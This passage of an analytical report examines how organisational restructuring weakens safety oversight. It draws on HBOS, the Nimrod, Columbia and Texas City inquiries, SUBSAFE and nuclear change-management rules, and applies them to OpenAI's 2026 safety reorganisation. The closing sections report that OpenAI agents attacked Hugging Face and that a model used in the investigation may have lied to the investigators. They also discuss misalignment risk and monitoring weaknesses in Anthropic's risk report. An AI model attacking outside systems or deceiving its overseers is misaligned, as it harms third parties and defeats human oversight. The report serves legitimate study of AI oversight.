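OpenAI also hasn't disclosed which policies the three broke, what information was involved, who investigated or who approved the dismissals. It is unclear whether OpenAI accuses all three of the same conduct, since Korbak and Wang say they were told quite different things.

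The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict METR's access. OpenAI hasn't openly done either, and in November it named METR among the four organisations that would assess it from inside. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed the researchers out of a general wish to get rid of METR. But the announcement came after a month of bad publicity, and it doesn't show whether staff now feel free to tell METR's assessors what they think.

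### Paul Moore and the reorganisation at HBOS

The removal of the head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank, shows how such a dispute can look once much more of the record is public. The bank was growing fast when Paul Moore took charge of group regulatory risk. His job was to make sure it followed the rules, and in 2004 his team was worried about the pressure on branch staff to sell. That November the chief executive, James Crosby, removed him. HBOS said it was reorganising its risk functions and his post no longer existed. It put those functions under a new group risk director, who came from the sales side of the bank.

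Moore claimed that HBOS had dismissed him for raising concerns. The bank asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and KPMG concluded in 2005 that the evidence didn't support his allegations and that the changes to the risk function were appropriate. Colleagues also told KPMG that he was difficult to work with. The Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, accepted the findings. But KPMG was also the bank's auditor, and the bank paid it large fees every year. Moore settled his legal claim in 2005 on terms that prevented him from discussing it.

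An outsider applying the usual tests in 2005 would have had good reason to side with HBOS. The bank had given a reason, and an investigation had cleared it. The only person who disputed this had a grievance and then went silent.

HBOS nearly collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over. In February 2009 Moore made his concerns public in written evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee. He said he had told HBOS's leaders that the bank was "going too fast" and had a "cultural indisposition to challenge". He also said his successor had never worked as a risk manager. Crosby, who had become deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, denied the allegations but resigned from that post the next day.

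By then everyone knew that HBOS had failed, and someone in Moore's position might sincerely remember his warnings as clearer than they had been. His evidence is stronger than ordinary hindsight because he had made the central complaint by 2005, when KPMG investigated it. The regulator had also warned HBOS in early 2004 that its leadership might produce a culture too focused on sales. This supports Moore's account, although he dealt with the regulator as part of his job and may have influenced its opinion.

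*An accident waiting to happen*, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' 2013 report on HBOS's failure, called the risk function "a cardinal area of weakness in the bank". The commission found that group risk had low status compared with the divisions that made the money. Successive group risk directors lacked experience of running a risk function and knew that their next promotion would come from elsewhere in the bank. HBOS had created the job of group risk director in the reorganisation that removed Moore.

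The later record supports Moore on the state of the risk function, and makes KPMG's approval of the changes look badly mistaken. It supports him less on where the danger was. The largest losses came from corporate lending, where bad loans cost about £25 billion, but much of his team's work in 2004 was on branch sales. It is also uncertain whether the bank would have listened to him if he had stayed.

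The record still didn't establish the motive. The commission was investigating why the bank failed, and its findings fit both an attempt to silence Moore and a sincere belief by the chief executive that a commercially minded manager would get more attention from the divisions than a compliance specialist whom many colleagues disliked. Only messages between Crosby and his fellow directors from before the decision could have shown which explanation was right, and nobody has published any that do.

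The most useful warning about the effect was the new director's career, which anyone could have looked up in 2004 without an inquiry. It showed that HBOS was giving control of its risk functions to someone who had never run one.

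## Accident inquiries that could read the internal record

Parliament's inquiry into HBOS never established why the bank had removed Paul Moore. The investigators of three fatal accidents saw more of what managers had written before the accidents, and could question many of them about it. The accidents were the break-up of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and the loss of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod in 2006. All three organisations had rearranged their safety work while cutting costs, and had given respectable reasons for the changes.

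The investigators had different powers. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated Texas City, can issue subpoenas. NASA set up the Columbia board itself, and the board promised witnesses confidentiality. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the Nimrod loss, couldn't compel anyone, including the Ministry of Defence, to give evidence or hand over documents. British inquiries without a statutory basis can't order people to produce documents or take evidence on oath, as Local Government Lawyer's *Ministers attacked for setting up public inquiries with inadequate powers* explains. According to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2007), the defence secretary promised Haddon-Cave all relevant papers and said that staff would be instructed to help. Their evidence couldn't be used to discipline them unless there was gross misconduct. This protection may have produced franker answers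 than a subpoena would have.

### From a savings target to a missed fire risk

Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and a very hot pipe ignited it, according to the summary of Haddon-Cave's review reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Manufacturers had introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the later reorganisations didn't create the danger, and Haddon-Cave wanted to know why nobody had found it.

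*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) begins with a 1998 government review that called for the army, navy and RAF to share more of their support. The three services increasingly fought together, and their separate supply systems duplicated a lot of work. Haddon-Cave agreed that these were good reasons for some merging. In April 2000 the ministry combined the three systems into a single Defence Logistics Organisation with 43,000 staff.

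General Sir Sam Cowan, the head of the Defence Logistics Organisation, announced that it would cut the cost of its work by 20% in five years. The government had already imposed a 3% cut in the defence budget over three years and assumed further efficiency savings of 3% a year for four years. The ministry deducted the expected savings from each year's budget in advance, so a department that failed to find them ran short of money. Asked where the 20% figure had come from, Cowan said, "It comes entirely from me." He added that it could have been 15% or 25%. He hadn't assessed how the whole target might affect safety, because he expected people to assess each change when they proposed it.

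By mid-2002 the organisation had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives but had achieved only 5.6% of the 20%. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, sped up the programme shortly before the invasion of Iraq increased the demands on his staff. Meanwhile, the ministry was merging or abolishing posts that had helped keep aircraft safe.

| When | What the ministry did | Why | What it lost |
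|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF | It was merging the three services' logistics | One senior engineer in charge of the safety of all RAF aircraft |
| After 2000 | Let full safety audits of aircraft teams lapse until late 2005 | Some staff thought they added little and cost money | Auditors with time to dig into a team's decisions |
| 2002 | Folded the RAF's flight safety inspectorate into a joint centre | The services had more joint units | Inspections of RAF stations, since the new centre could audit only headquarters |
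| 2004 | Merged technical support for land, sea and air | It could employ fewer people | Specialists who helped aircraft teams spot patterns in faults |
| About 2005 | Wound down an office that advised on aircraft safety | It had to fit two merged headquarters on one site | Outside audits of air stations |

Haddon-Cave counted ten such steps. He found it hard to say what effect any one of them had, but had no doubt that together they had seriously weakened the system.

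The steps mattered more because the ministry had also created about 100 project teams, each responsible for a type of equipment throughout its life. In each team, the same person was responsible for safety, cost and delivery, as in a company with an embedded safety team. Haddon-Cave didn't object to this in principle, but he thought an organisation moving to project teams needed stronger outside checks than before, and the ministry was removing the ones it had.

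George Baber was both the leader of the Nimrod team and its project engineer, so he had to check the safety of work he was under pressure to finish. A letter of November 2003 set out his responsibilities in 31 paragraphs, the last of which covered aircraft safety. Until 2005 his immediate managers were, in turn, a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of whom could realistically second-guess an engineer.

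Between 2001 and 2005, Baber's team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the Nimrod's safety case, a structured argument that the aircraft was safe to fly. This was the best chance to find the fire risk. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the one that probably destroyed XV230. Baber's team had put a fairly junior person in charge, didn't read the manufacturer's reports carefully, and later rated that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. In his view, Baber and a senior colleague failed partly because they were preoccupied with delivering the cuts and reorganisations, but this didn't excuse their failures.

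Audits gave no warning of this. Auditors called the team's safety system "comprehensive and robust" in February 2004, and praised its training records and hazard database in September 2005. Audits in those years tended to check whether teams followed their procedures. A team can keep a tidy list of hazards without understanding them, so a good audit result has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An AI company could likewise keep a tidy list of completed tests without understanding the risks, and an outsider would learn more from seeing what the testers did about a result that worried them.

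Haddon-Cave admired the system of the 1990s, when the Chief Engineer personally cross-examined the officers responsible for each type of aircraft. But that system also missed the danger, even though all the design flaws were in place by about 1989, which weakens his explanation. The older system never had the same opportunity to find it, because safety cases for military aircraft became compulsory only in 2002. Still, it seems safer to say that the reorganisations lowered the chance of finding the fault than that the old structure would have found it.

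A critic's website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, also disputes Haddon-Cave's starting date. It argues that a policy dating from 1988 had been weakening aircraft safety throughout the 1990s, partly under the Chief Engineer he praised. The site is openly hostile to the review, but some of Haddon-Cave's evidence is consistent with this argument. He reports that the RAF had lost more than half of its flight safety staff since a restructuring in 1996, two years before his account begins. If the decline was already under way, the later reorganisations deserve less of the blame.

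### Who paid NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had hit its left wing during launch. The Center for Public Integrity's *NASA's failure to ensure safety in human space flight* reports that the investigators were convinced NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

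The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calculated in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's budget lost 13% of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002. In 1995 a team led by Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, advised the agency that the shuttle was mature enough to need much less government supervision. The team thought NASA could restructure and shrink its safety and quality work without making the shuttle less safe. The next year NASA handed most of the shuttle's daily running to a single contractor. Much of what looked like duplication was one person checking another's work for mistakes, so it could seem wasteful when there were none to find.

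NASA set up a safety office at headquarters after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, as a presidential commission had recommended. By 2003 that office mostly dealt with policy, and the safety staff who worked on the shuttle got most of their funding from the shuttle programme, so the programme's managers were paying the people who were supposed to challenge them. An outsider looking at the organisation chart would have seen a separate reporting line and might have concluded that the safety team was independent.

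During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing to see how badly the foam had damaged it, but managers didn't pursue the requests. Safety staff said very little in the meetings where managers discussed the foam. NASA was also trying to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some managers had a screensaver counting down to that date.

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". The board wrote in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that this view of NASA's safety culture "did not reflect reality". So a company's statement that its testers have the authority to stop work is weak evidence that they could use it. It would be better to ask when somebody last stopped something, how long the delay was, and what job that person has now.

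### Cost cuts and a scattered safety group at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

BP acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998. Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* reports that Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said BP's 25% cut in fixed costs between 1998 and 2000 harmed the refinery's maintenance and infrastructure. Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007) reports that executives made the cuts without assessing how they would affect safety at the site.

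Amoco had a central group for process safety, which means preventing explosions, fires and leaks rather than slips and falls. After merging with Amoco, BP also divided that group's work among different parts of the company. This saved money, but the people responsible for process safety no longer reported to the refinery's senior managers.

Few workers at the refinery were getting hurt in everyday accidents, and BP treated the low injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe. But wearing gloves and holding the handrail don't protect a worker from an overfilled tower. An AI company could make the same mistake if it reported that its chatbot was giving fewer harmful answers while nobody checked whether its models could break out of a test.

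The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's internal list of key risks for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone". BP was seeking another 25% budget cut that year.

BP accepted that the accident had been preventable, but its spokesman told Oil & Gas Journal that the company didn't understand the basis for some of the board's comments. The cuts don't explain everything, since investigators traced attempts to replace the outdated vent system back to 1991, when Amoco still owned the refinery. As with the Nimrod, the danger existed before the reorganisation, but the reorganisation made it harder to get it fixed.

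### Drifting towards an edge that nobody can see

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, had described this kind of decline in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within a space with three edges. The organisation runs out of money at the first edge, its staff have more work than they can manage at the second, and the work stops being safe at the third. Managers push away from the first edge by cutting costs, and staff push away from the second by finding quicker ways to do their jobs. Both tend to move the work towards the third.

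People would stop if they could see that edge, but in a well-protected system they can't. If an aircraft depends on several checks and one lapses, it will usually keep flying, and the managers who dropped the check conclude that they can do without it. Each department may also not know which checks the others have dropped.

Suppose a dangerous fault causes an accident only if five independent checks all miss it, and each check misses 1 fault in 10. Five managers then each save money in a way that makes their own check miss 2 in 10:

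*chance that every check misses the fault: before = 0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000; after = 0.2⁵ ≈ 1 in 3,100*

An accident has become 32 times more likely, though each manager can truthfully say that their check still catches 80% of faults. Assessing each change separately, as Cowan expected people to do, would show five small losses. The true result could be worse, because checks are rarely independent. BAE Systems, Baber's team and QinetiQ all handled the Nimrod safety case, but Baber's team and QinetiQ relied on work they hadn't read properly.

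Rasmussen's model is hard to prove wrong, since almost any accident can be described afterwards as a drift past the limit of safe operation. It doesn't predict how fast an organisation will drift, and it can't show whether a particular merger brings it closer to that limit. It is useful because it explains how a safety process can get much weaker without anyone deciding to weaken it. It is also a reason to start the baseline several reorganisations back, which for OpenAI would mean 2023 rather than June 2026.

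### Two arrangements that went with better results

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is the usual example of resisting this drift. The submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, and the Navy started SUBSAFE that December. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and help it surface if water gets in.

SUBSAFE gives three jobs to different people. A programme manager controls the money and the schedule. A separate technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the manager can choose only from those. A third group audits the work, relying on test results and inspection records rather than assurances. In the mid-1980s the Navy reviewed whether its discipline had slipped, then reorganised to give the checkers more independence by creating a separate office for submarine safety and quality.

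The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by 2026. It has lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which wasn't SUBSAFE-certified. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because most of the 16 sank before the end of 1945 and submarines have improved much since then. But the Navy hasn't lost a certified submarine in more than 60 years, which would be surprising if SUBSAFE did nothing. The Columbia board recommended that NASA learn from SUBSAFE.

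Britain moved in a similar direction after the Nimrod review. Haddon-Cave recommended a single authority to regulate aircraft safety across all three services, and the defence secretary agreed in principle, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*.

When Paul O'Neill became chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987, by contrast, he made the managers who ran its businesses personally answerable for injuries. They had to tell him about any serious injury within a day and explain how they would prevent another. While he was in charge, Alcoa's rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by well over half. Injury rates also fell elsewhere in American industry, but by much less.

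Alcoa is some evidence that safety can improve when the people responsible for production are also responsible for safety. It is weaker evidence about testing AI models for rare and catastrophic abilities, because Alcoa's success was in reducing everyday injuries, the measure that misled BP. A plant manager also learns of a broken arm the same day, whereas a skipped test may have no visible result for years. And O'Neill wanted to hear bad news and had the power to act on it, so, as in the banking studies, the attention of the people at the top may have mattered at least as much as the reporting line.

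### Concealment and sincere mistakes

None of the three inquiries found that executives had reorganised safety staff in order to weaken safety. Haddon-Cave called the damage to aircraft safety "unintended, but undoubted". He also rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry was cavalier about safety, and blamed its structure, culture and procedures instead.

His questioning of Pledger produced a rare documented case of after-the-fact rationalisation. Asked whether the 20% target conflicted with supporting two wars, Pledger first said no and talked about delivering more with less. Haddon-Cave thought this answer contained "an element of ex post facto rationalisation". When the lawyers pressed him, Pledger said the target had already been in place and he couldn't ignore it. He told them "I tried to turn a requirement into a virtue" and said he had felt he should "Salute smartly and get on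 with it." A journalist with half an hour and no documents would probably have heard only the first answer.

Cowan's motives were harder to judge. He insisted that his 20% was only an aspiration and that setting up the new organisation had not led directly to any cuts in budgets or staff. Haddon-Cave rejected this as "somewhat naive, if not disingenuous". Even with the internal papers and the general in front of him, he didn't decide whether it was a sincere mistake or something closer to a pretext.

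He did find deliberate concealment lower down. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the safety case, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the job was finished, and deliberately didn't say how many hazards it had left open. A contractor hiding unfinished work is different from a ministry hiding its reason for a reorganisation, but unfinished work is easier to hide from a customer that has lost the people who used to check it.

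The evidence on BP is less clear. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". Executives who ask for further cuts after repeated warnings are harder to excuse than those who were never warned. But BP also paid for a separate inquiry, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, and his panel reported in 2007 that it didn't have enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety because of cost.

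These cases suggest that a harmful reorganisation is more likely to result from sincere decisions than to be a pretext, although three cases are too few to show how much more likely. They also weaken the common defence that a company's leaders meant well, since Cowan's belief in his programme, however sincere, did not protect the crew of XV230. It would be more useful to know whether anyone had worked out the combined effect of the changes before making them, as British nuclear sites have had to do since 2000.

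### What studying disasters leaves out

Governments set up inquiries like these after disasters, so the three organisations were chosen because they had failed. All of them had cut costs and reorganised in the years before, but so do many organisations that never have a serious accident. If 80% of comparable organisations did both in any given decade, the chance of finding both in all three by luck would be 0.8³, or about 51%. To learn how dangerous reorganisations are, someone would have to count the ones that ended well:

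*likelihood ratio = share of organisations with accidents that had reorganised ÷ share of organisations without accidents that had reorganised*

Nobody has measured the second share. The inquiries partly make up for this by tracing the consequences of particular decisions. Haddon-Cave could show that the Chief Engineer's audits stopped and that Baber's managers lacked engineering training, which is better evidence than the fact that a reorganisation came before a crash. But an investigator who knows there was a crash will look hardest for links that lead to it. Someone reviewing an air force that merged the same posts and lost no aircraft might have found just as many confused reporting lines and described them as temporary problems.

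Hindsight also affects how warnings look. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict. Those who were told how it ended thought that outcome had been more likely than those who weren't told. In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force was overstretched, with too few staff and failing morale. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". They look foolish now, but the passages Haddon-Cave quotes are about workload and resources and don't mention a hot pipe near fuel. The fleet also flew for another eight years before the fire, and other aircraft teams may have made similar complaints and never lost an aircraft. Hindsight is less of a problem for the Texas City warning, because the refinery's own staff had written down the outcome they feared in the year it happened.

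AI companies also differ from air forces and refineries in two relevant ways. The Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years, and a good engineer with time to look could have found its fault. A new AI model may have abilities that its makers have never tested for, so a company could keep every old test and still end up with a weaker safety process. The decline may also be much faster. Six years passed between Cowan's target and the fire, whereas an AI company can release several models and reorganise twice in a single year.

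Outsiders also depend more on the company's goodwill. Neither METR, which OpenAI commissioned to write an account of the Hugging Face attack, nor Haddon-Cave could compel anyone to hand over documents. But in Haddon-Cave's case, a minister had told Parliament that the papers would be available and would have had to explain himself there if they weren't.

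## Required disclosure and review by outsiders

A company that runs a British nuclear site must justify a reorganisation before it happens. Its licence has 36 standard conditions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. Under Licence Condition 36, the company must sort changes to its structure or resources by how much they could affect safety, write down why each one is safe, and halt a change if the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells it to. The government has accepted proposals to change who grants these licences and how, but the condition still applied when ONR updated its guide for inspectors, *LC 36*, in April 2026.

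This kind of procedure is called management of change. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, recommends a similar one for oil, gas and chemical sites in its 2003 information sheet, *Organisational change and major accident hazards*. Companies don't have to follow the sheet, but HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* calls it core guidance for onshore sites where a major accident could happen.

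HSE accepts that a company may reorganise for commercial reasons, and neither regulator requires the company to prove otherwise. The procedure produces evidence about how a change will affect safety, which is easier to establish than why executives wanted it.

### From the baseline to the later review

The company first needs a staffing baseline. At a nuclear site, this covers every post that could affect nuclear safety, even indirectly, and the number of staff and skills needed. Inspectors also check that the people in those posts can realistically do the work, because filling every post is weak evidence that they can.

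Next, in a step HSE calls mapping, the company lists the tasks of everyone the change affects, the skills and hours each task takes, and any duties outside their normal work, such as a role in emergencies. It then compares the old organisation with the new one, looking for tasks that nobody has taken over and people who now have too much to do. HSE advises involving the staff, since a site's safety depends partly on informal, unwritten knowledge.

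The risk assessment covers the new arrangement and the transition to it, when people are busy training and handing over work. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) tells inspectors to expect companies to classify a change by the harm it could do if they planned it or carried it out badly, ignoring any precautions they intend to take. Someone independent should challenge the classification, and a borderline case goes into the higher category. Companies also mustn't split a big change into small ones that look harmless separately, which ONR calls "salami slicing".

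Changes in the top category need ONR's agreement. For the second category, the company must give ONR at least 20 working days' notice, and ONR can insist on reviewing the change first. Smaller changes go into a register that inspectors can sample. The rules also apply to the board, and a company must consider decisions by its parent company that could affect the site. ONR can order a halt at any level but expects to do so rarely.

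Finally, the company checks the effects of the change. HSE recommends starting to measure before the change to get a baseline, and scheduling later reviews because some effects take six months to a year to appear. It also tells companies to be ready to reverse a decision. Both regulators prefer early signs of trouble, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, to counts of accidents.

Several changes in the same area trigger the procedure, even if replacing one person with another in the same job normally doesn't. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research, announced that its head of safety systems was leaving, and reportedly rearranged its Preparedness work. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired its Safety Advisory Group, also left that month. A nuclear company would have had to assess these changes together, though nothing suggests that OpenAI separated them to make them look smaller.

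### A complete record for an invented merger

Suppose an AI company wants to move its 12-person evaluation team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, into the research group that trains those models. It says the testers will find faults earlier. The record would start with a baseline from before anyone proposed the merger, listing every test, when the team last ran it and what the company did about any worrying result. The baseline would also show that the testers each work 35 hours a week, or 420 hours in total. The company would then map each duty.

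| Duty before the merger | Who did it | Who would do it afterwards | Problem to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for biological risks | Five biologists | The same five, for two-thirds of their time | Fewer hours for the same tests |
| Testing for hacking ability | Six engineers | The same six, for two-thirds of their time, with new automated tests | Nobody has checked that the automated tests find the same faults |
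| Answering alarms during training runs | Six testers in turn | Nobody | The new plan leaves it out |
| Combining the results before a launch | The team's leader | The head of research | The person who wants to launch would also sum up the risks |
| Warning other teams about odd behaviour | One biologist, out of habit | Nobody | It was never in a job description |

The testers would lose a third of their time because the head of research wants them to help improve the models. That leaves 280 hours a week for testing. If the automated tests save 60 hours, the gap is:

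*weekly shortfall = hours needed before − hours saved by automation − hours still available = 420 − 60 − 280 = 80*

The company could truthfully announce that every tester had kept their job while losing more than two people's worth of testing.

If this merger went badly, the company might release a model that helps people make weapons, so the merger belongs in the top category however careful the plan is. The company would also walk through some emergencies, as HSE recommends. In one, a tester finds four days before a launch that the model can break out of its test environment, and the head of research thinks the test is faulty. The record should show who decides and how the tester can reach them.

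The company should then give a solution, a date and a responsible person for each problem. It might hire three more testers, name people to respond to alarms, and ask someone outside research to combine the results. It would merge the teams only after making these changes, and not in the month before a launch. No regulator has ONR's role for AI companies, so the company might ask a board committee to approve the plan, with advice from an outside evaluator. The record should include any objections and the company's reply to each.

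Nine months later, a reviewer from neither group would repeat the baseline measurements. They would also check how many days passed between the last test result and each launch, and how often an objection delayed a launch. The company should already have written down which results would make it undo the merger.

A company could fill in this record dishonestly, and the Nimrod audits showed that tidy paperwork can hide poor understanding. But a false entry is easier to disprove than a general assurance. For example, if the record names three people who answer alarms, a reviewer can ask them whether they do.

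AI companies may object that they reorganise too often for such a procedure. ONR's categories partly deal with this, since only the biggest changes have to wait for its agreement. A harder problem is that nobody yet knows how many testers an advanced AI model needs, so the baseline can show that testing fell by a fifth but not whether there was enough to begin with.

### Exits that American companies must explain

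US securities law requires listed companies to explain certain exits, but not to justify a reorganisation. They give these explanations on Form 8-K, which they generally have to file with the SEC within four business days of an important event.

Item 4.01 of the form covers a change of auditor, the outside accounting firm that checks a company's accounts. The company has to state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. It must also describe any serious disagreement it had with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during roughly the previous two years, even if they resolved it. The company has to ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's description, and file the letter publicly.

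Item 5.02 applies a similar rule to directors. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows about the disagreement, the company must describe it and file any letter the director wrote about it. The company must also give the director a copy of its description and file any reply the director sends.

These rules make silence stronger evidence against a cut. In the invented example about departures, hearing no specific complaint from a departing head of safety lowered the probability of a cut only from 50% to 45%. Suppose a disclosure rule meant that outsiders heard about a disagreement in 70% of cuts and 5% of honest reorganisations. The likelihood ratio for silence would then be 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32, and the probability would fall from 50% to 24%. The real effect would be smaller if people avoided the rule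 by saying they were leaving for personal reasons.

Item 5.02 probably wouldn't cover a head of AI safety. Besides directors, it covers the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and other executives whose pay the company has to publish, usually the three best-paid. But when one of these executives leaves, the company only has to report the departure and its date, not the reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's interim head of safety systems, is two levels below the chief research officer, so even this weaker rule probably wouldn't apply to her.

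OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing by July 2026, and Anthropic had publicly filed its registration document by 27 October, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Once they list, a director who resigns over safety testing will trigger the fuller disclosure rule. The rule could still leave out the most relevant person at OpenAI, Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, he sits on the board of the foundation that controls the company but only observes meetings of the company's own board. If that is still so after the listing, he could resign over a launch without the company having to explain his resignation on Form 8-K.

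Listing on a stock exchange would also make misleading statements riskier, because investors can sue over them. They could sue over a false claim that every test had survived a merger, for example, provided the tests mattered to the company's value. Moving a dozen testers might not matter enough to that value. Annual reports have to give the total number of employees, but a company can usually leave out how many work on safety.

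### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about how they are following the framework, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

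These rules cover a reorganisation only if it affects the framework. If the framework names a team that must approve each launch, dissolving that team should require the company to publish the change and a reason for it. But the company can dissolve the team without changing the framework if it mentions only "qualified staff". SB 53 requires a description of the company's internal governance, but leaves companies a lot of freedom over how detailed to make it. A company that expects to reorganise often therefore has a reason to keep the description vague.

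SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. If such a report contributed to an employee's dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a stricter version of the Mt. Healthy rule. A tester could use SB 53 to report that a merger had ended a test promised in the framework. But the protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so if OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak over his messages to METR, as he says, those messages alone wouldn't qualify him for it.

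Congress could still override parts of the law. In late October, Mowshowitz wrote about a leaked federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have overridden a good deal of state law.

In Europe, the closest rules are in the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

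Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must decide who oversees their most serious risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who checks that it is adequate. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. One accepted way to comply is to assign monitoring to a senior executive who isn't responsible for research or product development.

Mia Glaese doesn't fit that description, because OpenAI made her vice president of research and safety in July. OpenAI may still be following the code, since it could have given the monitoring job to someone else or found another way to comply. The Commission's AI Office should be able to find out, because companies have to describe these responsibilities in the frameworks they send it and explain any updates. The public may see only a summary.

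Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a company to tell anyone before it moves a safety team, record what the team was doing, show who has taken over each duty, or check a year later whether the move worked. The code comes closer because it covers who is responsible for what. But a company could satisfy it with an accurate new list of responsibilities, even if its testers had only half as many hours as before.

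### What METR could examine at OpenAI

Outside reviewers can examine things that neither law makes public, but only as far as the company allows. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had planned to host them at its offices for two days but invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis, and they valued that use at about $400,000.

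Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they received about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including their unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't question it either.

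The investigators checked whether their data was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is much stronger than taking OpenAI's word for it, but it was possible only because of the later visits. The first set of records had fewer than 300 agents, and the extra data led the investigators to revise their report substantially.

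There was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation, but the investigators could state whether anything important was missing. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they marked. One of these concerned how the main model had been trained and used.

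The scope was a bigger limit, because the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. Their seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, were all about the models and the test they were taking. The agreed review period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

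The report provides good evidence about what the agents did but almost none about OpenAI's reorganisation. It can't show why a warning from late May never reached the people who needed it, or whether the merger in July slowed the response. To find out, the investigators would have needed staff emails, handover notes, and permission to interview managers about who knew what.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

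METR has reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report under two different sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions at its request.

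The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and didn't think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. The review is useful because the reviewers disagreed with the company on several points even though it had a veto. It also shows that someone who reads only the public report could overrate the safety process.

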